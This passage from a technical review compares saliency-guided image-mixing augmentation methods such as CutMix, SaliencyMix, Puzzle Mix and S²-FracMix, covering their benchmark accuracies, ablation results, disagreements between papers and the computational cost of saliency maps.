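Random selection accounts for about two thirds of the improvement on both networks, and the new labels account for the rest. The results support the concern about variety, but saliency still appears to help. When Park and colleagues lowered the threshold to let less salient regions into the patch, the error rose, and with no threshold it was close to CutMix's. On this evidence, a map is more useful for ruling out background than for finding the best point.

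Replacing the sum of the feature maps with a class activation map raised WideResNet-28-10's error from 15.32% to 15.70%. This supports Park and colleagues' choice of the sum, which doesn't use the label.

They tested the variety argument in two further ways. In one, they trained on a fifth of CIFAR-100 and made one to six mixed versions of each batch. Extra versions kept improving Saliency Grafting's results but not Puzzle Mix's, which suggests that Puzzle Mix's versions were too similar to add much.

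In the other, they removed the most salient quarter of each Tiny-ImageNet test image. The error rose from 35.16% to 52.19% for Saliency Grafting, from 36.61% to 55.89% for SaliencyMix, and from 35.79% to 66.23% for Puzzle Mix. Networks trained on the most salient regions seem to depend on them more. They didn't test CutMix, so the results don't show whether random patches would make a network even more robust.

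Saliency Grafting trains on the original images as well as the mixed ones, which complicates comparisons with results copied from other papers. One copied result is CutMix's error of 14.47% on PyramidNet-200, which is lower than the errors of SaliencyMix (14.74%), Puzzle Mix (14.78%) and Attentive CutMix (15.24%). But on WideResNet-28-10, SaliencyMix and Puzzle Mix beat CutMix by more than a percentage point.

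### How the methods compare in 2026

Islam and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison, testing S²-FracMix against nine other methods. They copied most of the older methods' results from the 2024 paper on AdAutoMix, a method that learns how to mix images during training. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of these tests.

| Method | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Birds, ResNet-50 |
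|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 78.04 | 61.68 | 70.04 | 76.83 | 82.38 |
| CutMix | 78.17 | 65.53 | 68.95 | 77.17 | 83.17 |
| SaliencyMix | 79.12 | 64.60 | 69.16 | 77.14 | 81.71 |
| ResizeMix | 80.01 | 63.74 | 69.50 | 77.42 | 83.41 |
| Puzzle Mix | 81.13 | 65.81 | 70.12 | 77.54 | 83.83 |
| AdAutoMix | 82.32 | 69.19 | 70.86 | 78.04 | 84.57 |
| S²-FracMix | 82.74 | 70.38 | 71.37 | 78.54 | 85.73 |

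Nine combinations of network and dataset on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet have results for both SaliencyMix and CutMix. SaliencyMix beats CutMix in four and loses in five, with an average lead of 0.03 points. ResizeMix has the same average lead over CutMix. Puzzle Mix beats CutMix in seven of the nine, by an average of 0.8 points. In six further tests on birds, aircraft and cars, SaliencyMix loses to CutMix five times.

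In their later paper on InstructMixup, Islam and colleagues list the same averages with spreads of 0.05 to 0.2 points. SaliencyMix's lead of 0.95 points on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 and its deficit of 0.93 on Tiny-ImageNet are both much larger than that, so these results are not just noise. Cutting around the peak seems to help in some set-ups and hurt in others.

S²-FracMix ranks first, but only part of its lead comes from saliency. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, mixing an image with salient patches of itself raised accuracy from 78.04% to 79.54%. Adding fractals raised it to 81.73%, and switching at random between this method and Mixup, CutMix and ResizeMix raised it to 82.74%. On the car photographs, treating a patch's salient and other pixels alike lowered accuracy only from 92.78% to 91.87%. Ordinary training reached 85.52%. The generative editing in InstructMixup added another 0.2 or 0.3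 points in each of the ten tests on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet.

Saliency may work better for blending than for cutting. Kang and Kim tested ResNet-18 on bird photographs, where plain Mixup reached 67.36% accuracy. Using a saliency map computed from the image alone to set the blend at each pixel raised this to 70.80%, and pairing images whose salient regions don't overlap raised it to 71.95%. Of the cutting methods, SaliencyMix reached 63.48%, slightly below CutMix's 63.64%. With ResNet-50, SaliencyMix was almost six points behind CutMix. Bird species can differ in small details anywhere on the body, so a patch around one high-contrast point may leave out the details that matter. On ImageNet, the image-only version improved on Mixup by much less, with an error of 22.80% against 22.97%.

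Rankings of methods can also reverse between papers that seem to run the same test. With WideResNet-28-10 and 50 CIFAR-100 images per class, Kang and Kim report accuracies of 50.13% for Puzzle Mix and 42.81% for CutMix. The error rates Park and colleagues report for the same task correspond to accuracies of 45.31% for Puzzle Mix and 47.10% for CutMix. These differences are far larger than most of the gains researchers credit to saliency.

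### What the maps cost

The time needed to compute an image-only map depends heavily on the software. In Kang and Kim's tests on bird photographs, SaliencyMix added 353% to the training time with batches of 16, 702% with batches of 32 and 923% with batches of 64. One likely reason is that larger batches speed up training on the graphics processor but not the saliency detector. The overhead of GuidedMixup's spectral-residual version hardly changed with the batch size.

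Most of this computation is avoidable, because a map computed from the image alone doesn't change as the network learns. A program can compute the map once, store it, and crop or flip it with the image. Qin and colleagues estimate that SaliencyMix adds 280 GPU-hours to a 300-epoch ImageNet run. If that figure assumes a new map in every epoch, computing each map once would take about one GPU-hour. For InstructMixup, Islam and colleagues report that saliency detection on CIFAR-100 took half a minute, while training ResNet-50 took 198 minutes.

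The computation for gradient maps is harder to reduce, because the maps change as the network trains. In the same tests, Puzzle Mix's overhead stayed between 134% and 140% at every batch size, while Co-Mixup's reached 717% for batches of 64.

Because saliency maps add this much computation, a saliency-guided method needs to beat CutMix with the same amount of computation, not just the same number of epochs. Published ImageNet results allow a rough comparison for ResNet-50. After 100 epochs, Park and colleagues report errors of 22.49% for Puzzle Mix and 22.92% for CutMix. If Puzzle Mix's overhead on ImageNet is similar to that on the bird photographs, its 100 epochs take about as long as 240 epochs of CutMix. After 300 epochs, CutMix's error is 21.40%. The training settings differ, but extra epochs of CutMix appear to be a better use of the time than Puzzle Mix's saliency maps.
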